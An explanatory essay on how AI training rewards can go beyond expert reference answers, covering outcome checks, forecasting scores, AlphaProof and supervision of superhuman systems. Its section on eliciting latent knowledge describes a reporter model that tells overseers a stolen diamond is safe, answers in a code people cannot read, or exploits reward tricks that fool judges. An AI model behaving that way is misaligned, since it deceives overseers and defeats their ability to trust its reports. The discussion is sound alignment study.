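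One response is to train a model to split questions itself. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write subquestions and rewards it when they help another model reach the right answer. *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to ask and answer its own subquestions about an image, and rewards it for following the required format and getting the final answer right. Both methods require a known final answer, so developers can train with them only on questions that experts can answer.

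Finding what is missing can also be a subquestion. The transit example from Christiano and colleagues includes a search for risks and possible problems with each design. A model could use such a search to suggest asking a biologist about the factory site. This helps only if the model thinks of the problem or knows where to look, and if the expert recognizes that the suggestion matters.

#### When the parts affect each other

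Some answers depend on how the parts interact. A heart specialist and a kidney specialist can each recommend the right drug for their own condition, and the two drugs can still be dangerous in combination. A pharmacist could answer an extra subquestion about the interaction. But ten drugs make 45 pairs to check, and some dangers may arise only when a patient takes three or more drugs together.

Other insights may not divide into smaller parts. An experienced doctor may recognize a rare disease from the overall picture when no single symptom points to it. Deng and colleagues expect their method to work less well on tasks that need "holistic intuition". Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that solving parts independently can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole.

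They reply that the split is only a training aid. The model learns to answer the original question directly and may find its own way of seeing the whole problem. This answers the worry about efficiency, because a split used only in training can be slow and clumsy. It doesn't help when no set of subquestions leads to the better answer, since the team then can't produce that answer for the model to learn from.

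### Letting a second model challenge weak parts

A second model could look for errors in the references and ask the experts to reconsider the doubtful ones. Suppose the ten references are each 95% reliable. If the model finds four out of five wrong ones and the experts correct them, each reference becomes 99% reliable, and the chance that all ten are right rises from 60% to 90%. But a persuasive model can also talk experts out of correct answers. If that happened to 1% of the correct ones, the chance would rise only to 82%.

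In *debate*, a related proposal, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. An expert judge can then concentrate on the points in dispute instead of checking every part. Christiano and colleagues compare debate with their own method, amplification, in which an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion. The answer in debate comes from a model defending a position, so that model has an incentive to hide weaknesses and its opponent has an incentive to expose them.

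Challengers are less useful when the expert can't tell whether an objection is sound. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) lists debate and models that write critiques as ways to supervise difficult work, but treats helping experts with extremely hard tasks as unsolved. Developers could keep splitting a disputed part until an expert can judge it, or train a judge on easier questions and use it on the harder ones, as in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Neither option catches a mistake that the expert, the policy and the challenger all share.

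## Rewarding what happens instead of what the expert said

A mistake that the expert, the policy and the challenger all share can still show up in the results. If every doctor believes a useless drug works, no debate among them will expose the mistake, but patients who take the drug will recover no faster than those who don't. An *outcome check* bases the reward on what happened or on a mechanical test, not on an expert's opinion of the answer. The five-step argument assumes a reference answer that nothing can outscore. An outcome check has no such answer, so a policy that gets better results than the expert earns a higher reward, even if no expert would have approved of its method.

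### The same forecast under two rewards

Suppose an expert gives a bill a 60% chance of passing when its true chance is 80%. An agreement reward is highest for a forecast of 60%. Developers can instead wait for the vote and use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. The result $y$ is 1 if the bill passes and 0 if it fails. For a forecast $q$ and a true chance $p$, the average penalty is

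$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The term $p(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of the event itself, 0.16 in this case, which no forecaster can avoid. The other term is the forecaster's own error. The expert's forecast of 60% has an expected penalty of 0.20, and the better forecast of 80% has an expected penalty of 0.16. An agreement reward that deducted the squared distance from the expert's forecast would take 0.04 from the better forecast and nothing from the expert's. It would favor the expert's forecast by the same margin that the outcome-based reward favors the better one.

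Some outcome checks work less well. If the reward is 1 for favouring the side that turns out to be right, and that side had an 80% chance, forecasts of 60%, 80% and 100% all earn 0.80 on average, so the reward doesn't discourage exaggeration. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that models trained with right-or-wrong rewards will be overconfident. Statisticians call a score *proper* if an honest forecast gets the best average, as it does with the Brier score. *AlphaBet* (2026) extends this result to systems that revise their forecasts as news arrives. The system that scores best reports, on each date, the probability that the information available by then supports. What the reward can teach is still limited by the available information, but not by an expert's reading of it.

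### Rewards taken from the environment

Silver and Sutton blame this limit on human prejudgement, which they propose replacing with *grounded rewards*, signals that come from the system's environment. A health assistant could learn from a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from exam results. A system that designs materials could learn from measurements of their strength.

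People can supply these signals too. Someone who eats a cake and calls it dry is reporting a consequence, which Silver and Sutton count as grounded, whereas a chef who predicts from the recipe that the cake will be dry is judging in advance.

No single signal suits every user, so one proposal is a reward that users can adjust. A neural network would take the system's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number as the reward. It might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction would be used to retrain the network, while the policy learns from the signals the network has selected. If a runner's step count rises but the runner complains of sore knees, the network can give steps less weight. A small amount of user feedback could therefore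 guide a large amount of learning from measurements.

This arrangement corrects only the harms that users notice and connect to the system. A runner who feels fine while wearing out a joint has no reason to complain. Silver and Sutton compare the process to people revising the goals they set for each other, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee perfect alignment. They describe the idea without testing it, so evidence has to come from fields where people already check outcomes.

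### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the cleanest outcome check. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small trusted program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid. It doesn't compare the proof with anyone else's.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned from this check. According to Silver and Sutton, it started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated a hundred million more. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the training:

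1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict text and code, then to imitate about 300,000 single steps from human proofs.
2. A language model translated about a million ordinary mathematics problems into some 80 million formal statements.
3. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a tree search inspired by AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi.
4. Lean checked the attempts, and the network learned from the successful ones.

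Mistranslations in the second step did little harm because a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise. If the resulting statement is false, AlphaProof can try to disprove it.

AlphaProof's reward subtracts one point for each step of a proof, so a five-step proof scores −5 and a twelve-step proof scores −12. (When a proof splits into branches, only the longest counts.) The policy that solved 17 × 23 in one step lost marks for departing from the expert's method, but under AlphaProof's reward the shorter route would score higher.

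AlphaProof's success on problems held back from training rose steadily from the level it had reached by imitation. The table shows the final results on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (excluding geometry) and the Putnam competition for undergraduates. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve.

| Computing time per problem | Olympiad problems proved (%) | Putnam problems proved (%) |
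|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one chip | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 chip-days, with extra training | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 chip-days, with extra training | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The best competing system in the paper, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, proved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with a separate system for geometry, it scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Each of its three solutions took two to three days, far longer than contestants have.

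These results show a policy improving well beyond the proofs it first imitated. They don't show that it surpassed the best mathematicians, and it didn't solve the two combinatorics problems. Even when the reward has no upper limit, a policy can learn only from the solutions it is able to find.

#### OpenAI's mathematics releases

More recent results extend to research mathematics. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with Lean versions of the proofs. Quartz reported that every step of all ten passed Lean's check.

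A much larger release followed on October 6, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

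Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. Lean would reject a formal version of an argument with such an error, which a human referee might miss. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

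The release shows that a mechanical test can verify answers to questions no expert had answered, as an outcome check requires. It doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from training on rewards based on such checks.

### Forecasts that events can settle

Forecasts can be graded against what happens, but developers must wait for the outcome. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) avoided the wait in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* by using questions that had already been settled. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, and gave a model with 14 billion parameters only the headlines from before a chosen date. The reward was the negative Brier score, which is higher the closer the predicted probability is to the actual outcome. A second experiment added 100,000 automatically generated questions. They tested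 on 1,265 Polymarket questions from after the training period.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1, a much larger model | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket's prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. Training closed about 39% of the gap between the original model and the market, so the human bettors remained clearly ahead. The comparison favors the market, because it pools many people's judgments and the bettors could use more than headlines. In a simulation, betting on the trained model's forecasts still returned more than 10%, which suggests the forecasts contained some information missing from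 the prices.

#### How a good score can teach overconfidence

Turtel and colleagues found that one detail of the update could undo the benefit of a proper score. Suppose an event has an 80% chance, and the policy makes one forecast of 80% and another of 100%. If the event happens, the forecasts score −0.04 and 0. If it doesn't, they score −0.64 and −1. The honest forecast of 80% has the better average score, −0.16 compared with −0.20.

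If the training software divides by the standard deviation, as Su and colleagues' does, the better forecast always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the difference. The forecast of 100% is the better one 80% of the time, so its adjusted score averages +0.6 and training makes it more common. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten points of 0% or 100%, compared with 7.9% without it.

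#### Questions made from the news

Another weakness of yes-or-no questions is that bad reasoning often leads to the right answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) used questions with many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. Language models used about 248,000 news articles to write and filter the questions, leaving 52,183. The policy gives its best guess and a probability $q$ that the guess is right. A right guess scores $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one $-q^2$.

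If the policy is right with probability $p$ and honestly reports $q = p$, its average score is

$$p\big[1-(1-p)^2\big] - (1-p)\,p^2 = p^2$$

On a hard question, where $p$ is 5%, doubling the chance of a right answer raises the average score only from 0.0025 to 0.01, which does little to encourage the search for better guesses. A plain reward for right answers would rise from 0.05 to 0.10, but it doesn't encourage honest probabilities. Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding the Brier score alone reduced exploration on hard questions and rewarding accuracy alone hurt calibration, so they combined the two. Their 8-billion-parameter model then matched much larger commercial models on events from May to August 2025.

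A 2026 survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, notes that researchers haven't tested whether the gains from such generated questions carry over to expert tournaments or real-money betting. The experiments show that outcome checks improve forecasts, but they haven't yet produced a forecaster that beats the best humans.

### Patients' reports of pain

Pierson and colleagues (2021) provide an earlier example from medicine, though they trained a model to make predictions and did not use the reinforcement learning loop. They trained it on patients' own reports of pain instead of radiologists' grades, and it detected what the grades had missed. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the work as a case study of bias in pain diagnosis and notes that Pierson and colleagues built the model specifically to reduce health disparities.

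Suppose 100 patients report severe knee pain and radiologists grade 30 of their X-rays as nearly normal. Training a model to match the grades would penalize it for detecting a problem in those 30 images, while training it to predict the patients' reported pain would reward it. If the grades miss problems that are more common in one group of patients, a model that matches the grades would put that group at the same disadvantage.

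The patient is the best available authority on whether something hurts, so a patient's report of pain is closer to an outcome than to an opinion. But it doesn't establish what causes the pain. A feature of the X-ray can help predict pain without causing it, in which case treating that feature might bring no relief. To learn which treatment works, a policy needs the results of treatments, which are much harder to get than reports of pain.

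### Waiting, paying and allowing for luck

AlphaProof could learn from millions of attempts because Lean checks a proof without waiting for a real-world result. Even so, its main training took the equivalent of about 4,000 chips running for 20 days. Silver and Sutton point out that trials of a new drug can't finish overnight, however good the drug's design, and suggest that such delays could naturally slow AI progress. The same delays limit how often a policy trained on real-world results can try something.

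Using past events avoids the delay but risks giving away the answer. Search engines can return articles updated after the event, and a question can contain hints about the outcome. When Chandak and colleagues left such hints in the training questions, training made their model worse at forecasting. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in order of date, because on a second pass the model began to learn what had happened instead of how to forecast.

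Luck also makes rewards based on outcomes noisy. In the example of the bill, the vote fails 20% of the time, and when it does, the expert's forecast of 60% scores better than the correct forecast of 80%. The correct forecast scores better by an average of 0.04 per question, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.16, so a developer would need 64 similar questions before the expected advantage was twice its standard error. The expert's answer doesn't depend on how the vote turns out, so rewarding agreement with it can give a clearer signal in the wrong direction.

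#### Seeing only one result per patient

A forecast usually can't affect the event it predicts, so one result is enough to score every forecast of that event. Advice can affect what happens, so one result may not be enough to score every alternative. *Narrow Decision Models* gives the example of a message sent to one department. The result shows whether that department was the right one, but if it wasn't, the result doesn't show which would have been.

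Medical records have the same gap, and they also reflect the doctors' choices. Suppose doctors give drug A mostly to severe cases and drug B mostly to mild ones:

| | Mild cases | Severe cases | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered on drug A | 18 of 20 | 40 of 80 | 58 of 100 |
| Recovered on drug B | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72 of 100 |

Drug A has the higher recovery rate in both groups, 90% to 80% in one and 50% to 40% in the other, but a policy rewarded by overall recovery rates would learn to recommend drug B. If the records include severity, developers can compare patients who were similarly ill. But doctors also base their choices on things they don't write down, so their judgment can still affect the reward even though no doctor wrote a reference answer.

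A policy that makes its own choices can avoid this problem. If it chooses an option with probability $p_a$, one possible reward is

$$r_a = c_a - p_a$$

where $c_a$ is 1 if the choice turns out to be right and 0 if not. A right choice made with probability 0.7 earns 0.3, and a wrong one loses 0.7. *Narrow Decision Models* gives a short proof that, on average, this reward moves the policy in the direction that lowers its Brier score, even though it sees only one result at a time.

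The policy must then act on its uncertain choices, and some of them will be bad. Sending a message to the wrong department wastes an hour. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a recovery rate of 80% from one of 75% takes about 1,000 patients on each treatment. If the policy's new treatment is worse, about 50 of the patients who try it will not recover but would have on the other treatment. A failed proof harms nobody, which is one reason outcome checks have advanced furthest in mathematics.

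### Choosing what to measure

Experts still contribute to this kind of training. They wrote the formal statements of the 2024 Olympiad problems for AlphaProof, and in forecasting someone has to choose the source that will settle each question. Chandak and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether an answer named the same person as the news report. Their model judges were at least 95% accurate on such short answers.

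People can often state a goal without knowing how to reach it. A mathematician can write down a conjecture that nobody can prove, and a patient can want the pain to stop without knowing which treatment would work. A reward based on whether the goal is reached is limited by how well it measures what people want, not by the expert's skill at solving the problem.

A poor measure of outcomes can set a low limit on what training teaches. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* cites a study of an algorithm for allocating health resources, which found that measures such as health costs may disadvantage Black patients. Spending reflects the care patients received, which may be less than they needed. If two patients are equally sick, but one costs $6,000 instead of $10,000 because she has trouble seeing a doctor, a model trained on costs learns to treat her as healthier. More data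 won't correct this, because new records repeat the same mistake. Similarly, a tutor rewarded for exam results has no reason to teach anything the exam leaves out.

Even Lean verifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. An expert still has to check that the statement means what it should and judge whether it was worth proving. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist, looked at 30 of OpenAI's October manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had been formally verified. Hubert and colleagues say that giving AI a sense of which mathematics is interesting or beautiful is an open question. A developer who had mathematicians rate theorems for interest and used the ratings as a reward would again be relying on human prejudgement.

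The choice among proper scoring rules matters less. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained versions of a model with different scores and tested them on 965 new questions. Every trained version had a lower Brier score than the original model, although the version trained on the Brier score had the lowest. An honest forecast gets the best score on average under any proper rule, so the choice of rule affects how the policy learns more than which forecast it should learn to give.

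### Rewards that mix outcomes with agreement

Many tasks have parts that outcome checks don't cover. A treatment plan should help the patient recover, but it should also be clear and respect the patient's wishes. A developer might reward the plan if the patient recovers and score its other qualities against a doctor's reference plan.

For a forecast, the effect of mixing is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the reward comes from the Brier score and the rest from squared distance to the expert's forecast $e$. The best-scoring forecast is then

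$$q^* = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)e$$

If the reward gives equal weight to the outcome and to agreement with the expert, the policy learns to answer 70% when the true chance is 80% and the expert forecasts 60%. Rewarding agreement still makes the answer less accurate, but by less than when agreement is the only reward.

When the choice is between separate options rather than points on a sliding scale, giving agreement even a small share of the reward can cancel the benefit of rewarding outcomes. Suppose a new plan raises the chance of recovery from 70% to 75%, but OpenAI's medical judge gives it 0.43 for agreement and gives a copy of the doctor's plan 1.00. The new plan gains 0.05 on outcomes and loses 0.57 on agreement, so it earns more only if outcomes make up at least 92% of the reward. If the judge gives it 0.92 for agreement, outcomes need to make up only about 62%. Useful improvements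 in medicine are often small, whereas a judge can deduct a lot for a different choice of words or drug.

An added reward does no harm if the best answer can earn all of it. *AlphaBet* adds a penalty only for badly formatted forecasts and proves that this leaves the best forecasts unchanged. A reward for agreeing with the expert fails this condition whenever the best answer differs from the expert's on something the judge compares.

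The ceiling therefore remains where no outcome is available. A policy could surpass the doctor at choosing treatments and still learn to explain them only as well as the doctor does. The two parts can also conflict. If the reference explanation justifies the doctor's treatment, a policy that recommends a better one has to justify a different choice and loses marks for it. Developers could score the explanation by whether patients understand it and follow the plan, so that it too would be rewarded by outcome. Turtel and colleagues used a simpler method in their large forecasting run, adding a bonus for the judged quality of the model's explanation. The bonus needs no reference answer, but it depends on the judge's standard for a good explanation.

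## Supervising systems more capable than any expert

Some outcomes, such as whether a dam will last a century, won't be observed in time to train on, so developers rely on expert answers instead. In the earlier examples, the main drawback of doing this was a missed improvement. But a policy may contain information that the reference author lacks and use it elsewhere, for instance to make predictions. The reward can then also favour an answer that contradicts that information.

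### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model called the predictor receives camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions by the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search program then picks the actions whose predicted footage people like best. Some action sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake. The footage would look perfect, but the model must have taken the swap into account to predict it.

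The obvious remedy is to ask the model by adding a second output, the *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on reference answers that people write for scenes simple enough to understand. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which puts the predictor's information into human terms, or a *human simulator*, which gives the answer a person would reach from the footage. After the swap, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

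If people mislabel some of the scenes, the simulator scores higher than the translator because it repeats their mistakes, just as copying the expert scored higher than answering correctly in the yes-or-no example.

Developers could take the earlier precaution of using only questions that people answer correctly. This removes the penalty for honesty, but the translator and the simulator now both match every label, so the reward favours neither. Christiano and colleagues worry that training could then produce the simulator, because nothing in the score rules it out, though they don't claim that it would.

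### Attempts to separate them

Christiano and colleagues test each proposed solution by looking for a plausible case in which it would fail, and they reject the proposal if they find one. Their counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

Their first proposal is to have one person operate the vault, try to fool the others and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of three others sees nothing wrong. Training now penalizes a reporter that simulates this observer, because its answers contradict the operator's labels. But a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all 100 weaknesses would match the labels and still miss an attack that relies on physics no human understands.

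AI assistants could teach the operator more physics, perhaps through debate or iterated amplification, which would widen the range of scenes that people can label correctly. But learning to predict something may take far less compute than learning to explain it. Christiano and colleagues give the example of protein folding, where a model that explains each shape could take much more compute to train than one that only predicts it. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human could then match every label and still miss what only the predictor has learned.

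A more speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. The picture that predicts best might describe matter in unfamiliar terms that don't include diamonds or robbers. People who adopted it could predict the footage but might not know how to answer the question about the diamond.

Other proposals reward a property that an honest reporter should have. A simulator's answers depend only on what a person would see, so they should vary less with the predictor's internal state than a translator's do. Developers could therefore reward answers that vary more with that state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could get around this. It could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a person would find consistent with the footage, which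 would make its answers vary more without making them more honest.

The contest entry *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* makes the predictor rely on the reporter's answers. If those answers don't reveal the theft, the predictor's forecasts get worse because it lacks that information. This works only if training includes scenes where such information improves the forecast. The reporter might also learn to answer in a code that people can't read, which would help the predictor without informing them.

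In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress or get a clear sense of the difficulty by the end of 2022. The contest announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, states that the organizers didn't know how to do direct translation. The experiments of 2025 and 2026 described below haven't settled the problem.

### When agreement falls

Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and an expert's reference answers are right on 900 of them. The model agrees with 940 of the reference answers before an update and 900 after it. The model may have stopped repeating 40 of the expert's mistakes, or it may now get 40 questions wrong that it used to get right.

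| | Before the update | If it corrected 40 expert mistakes | If it lost 40 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a right reference | 870 | 870 | 830 |
| Agrees with a wrong reference | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Total agreement | 940 | 900 | 900 |
| Right answers | 900 | 940 | 860 |

The developer sees only the total agreement. If $A$ is the model's rate of agreement, $e$ the expert's accuracy and $S$ the share of questions on which the model repeats the expert's mistake, then

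$$\text{accuracy} = A + (1-e) - 2S$$

When $A$ and $e$ are both 0.9, $S$ can be anything from 0 to 0.1, so the model's accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%. Knowing how good the experts are doesn't narrow this range, because the developer would also need to know which mistakes the model shares with them.

Having a second expert review the 100 disagreements might not help. The model is right on 70 of them after the good update and on 30 after the bad one. Suppose the reviewer shares 80% of the first expert's misconceptions and judges everything else correctly. The reviewer then sides with the model on 14 disagreements after the good update and 6 after the bad one. Both updates look like failures, so a cautious developer would undo the good one, even though it raised accuracy from 90% to 94%.

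Letting the model argue its case might help, but training on human approval can make a model more convincing without making it more accurate. The developer's best evidence would be the model's accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known, if those questions are similar enough to the ones that matter.

### Training on the model's own consistent labels

If expert labels hold back a stronger model, developers could try leaving them out, which goes a step further than weak-to-strong training. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had the model label the data itself, using a method called internal coherence maximization. It searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

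$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label, and $P_\theta$ is the probability the model gives that label after seeing all the other labelled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the labels mark which sums are correct, the model can predict each label from the rest. It could do the same if every label were "true", so the score also subtracts contradictions, such as two solutions to one problem that give different answers but are both labelled "true".

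The search starts with about eight randomly labelled examples. It then picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and early in the search it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score. The finished labels serve as training data.

The table compares models that learned from different labels. The supplied labels are correct answers, except on the last task, where each came from a single human annotator.

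| Task | Supplied labels (%) | GPT-4o's labels (%) | Model's own labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school mathematics | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

The blog task is the one where the model clearly outperforms people. Five annotators were right only 60% of the time on 100 test pairs, and 53.8% of the time on the examples they labelled for training. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the earlier formula implies that each extra point of accuracy would raise its agreement with those training labels by less than 0.08 points, so training on them would barely reward skill. Wen and colleagues found that the model did much better when trained on its own labels than on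 the annotators'.

The researchers also trained a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They had the model label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and used the reward model's scores to train the assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained on Anthropic's production-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus produced these scores, so they depend on another model's judgment. Anthropic's summary of an earlier version of the experiment, which used the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, reports a clearer advantage for the method without human labels.

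The method can bring out only concepts that are already natural to the model. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the model did no better than chance. Nobody could have inferred this preference from the poems alone. A developer who wants a treatment plan to follow a particular hospital's policy would have the same problem.

#### Later criticism

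In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that much simpler methods did nearly as well. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labelled ones. Feeding its predictions back as new examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of it. Much of the original gain may therefore have come from showing the model what the task was.

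Whether label-free training matched training on correct labels also depended on the amount of data. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, correct labels added about ten percentage points of accuracy. Their own label-free methods gained less or nothing, and some fell almost to chance. They didn't test the original method at this size. They argue that a large set of correct labels teaches the model something new, which the model's own labels can't do.

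Two of the original results look weaker after this work. In the misconceptions test, the rule for contradictions used the correct answers to decide which labels had to match, so it could leak information. On the blog task, the untrained model already scored about 75%, not the roughly 65% reported in the original paper, and many correct examples raised this only to about 78%. The model still easily beat the annotators, but there was little room for any labelling method to improve it.

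Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the method. With the published code, label accuracy on the helpfulness task rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the run finished. A developer without correct labels wouldn't know when to stop the run. However, one of the original researchers had independently replicated the findings with different code.

The most serious criticism concerns tasks where the model can easily notice something other than the truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested related methods on harder data in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). In one experiment, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, the model had to judge whether political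 statements were true, but nearly every method tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

Methods also performed poorly when dangerous examples were rare. Canavan and colleagues trained methods to recognize malicious computer commands using examples that were at least 99% safe. They scored how well each method ranked malicious commands below safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. No method trained on these examples scored above 0.75. A method trained instead on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 with a large model, but only 0.67 with a smaller one. Combining methods helped somewhat, but no approach was reliable on all the tests. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, where there are no correct labels to reveal them.

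The experiment with the agreeing character resembles the problem of the two reporters. A set of labels that follows what experts would say can be as consistent and predictable as one that follows the truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains that favouring coherent answers can still work because it uses what the model learned from its original training text to avoid overfitting. But people wrote most of that text, and if their misconceptions fit together well, a search for coherent labels may find them.

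### Why a developer might want the limit

A hospital may prefer a system that gives the answers its own doctors would give, because they can follow its reasoning, recognize its usual mistakes and explain its decisions to patients. Suppose this system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch eight in ten of its mistakes. Suppose also that a more capable system is wrong 5% of the time, but its mistakes are unfamiliar and reviewers catch only one in ten. After review, 2% of the first system's answers are still wrong, compared with 4.5% of the second's. The more capable system would need an error rate below about 2.2% to be safer.

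The same reasoning applies to the much larger risks from very capable systems. In *Against mimicry*, a post on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Its main attraction is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A perfect copy of a user who wouldn't plot to seize power wouldn't do so either. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) find fault with six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

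The idea applies widely because much ordinary machine learning already copies people, as Christiano (2016) points out in *How common is imitation?*. Translation systems copy translators, and image recognition systems copy the people who labelled the images.

But Christiano thinks the copycat has a serious flaw, which he illustrates with a robot that learns to stack blocks by imitating a human. The human stacks the blocks in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the human does. If the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the human did and 0 otherwise, the robot gets 0 for stacking slowly and an average of 0.05 for knocking the blocks over, so it maximizes its reward by failing every time.

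The robot would do better to aim only to stack the blocks at its own speed. A judge that compared only the finished piles would give slow stacking a score of 0.95. Christiano's post suggests falling back on maximizing either a score for outcomes or a rater's opinion of the imitation. He calls this sensible but recognizes that maximization has its own problems.

Expert references can create the same problem. Suppose a radiologist writes a reference answer after looking at an X-ray, but the policy receives only the patient's written history. The honest answer would be that the history doesn't settle the question. That answer never matches the reference, whereas a confident guess sometimes does. An exact-match reward therefore teaches the policy to guess confidently, as if it had seen the image.

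Agreement rewards are also less safe than faithful imitation would be. The policy's reasoning doesn't have to resemble the expert's, and training strengthens any trick that fools the judge, whether or not an expert would use it. Limiting the model's answers also doesn't limit the information it has. In the vault, the human simulator gives answers that every reviewer would approve, because it leaves out anything the reviewers couldn't have discovered themselves. For the hospital, a limit at expert level works best when the system has little important information that the doctors lack.

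### References as one part of training

Few developers train a model on expert references alone. A model could learn to reason by training on mathematics and coding problems, where programs can check the answers, and then apply that skill to medicine or law. The references would then shape its answers to medical questions without limiting how well it can reason about them.

The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), published in August, describes training that mixes sources in this way. It sorts training methods into five levels by how much continuing human input they need:

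- L0: people supply an answer or judgment for each training question.
- L1: people's standards go into a reusable judge or rubric.
- L2: rewards come mainly from other evidence, such as program tests or agreement among the model's own answers.
- L3: the system also generates or selects its own tasks.
- L4: tasks, rewards and policy develop together, while people set the goals and safety limits and check the results.

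Expert references belong at L0 when someone must write a new one for each question, even if a program does the scoring. A single pipeline can combine several levels. Seed1.5-Thinking, for example, uses a model to check answers on tasks with known solutions and a learned reward on open-ended tasks. Yang and colleagues note that such combinations widen coverage only when their parts fail in different ways.

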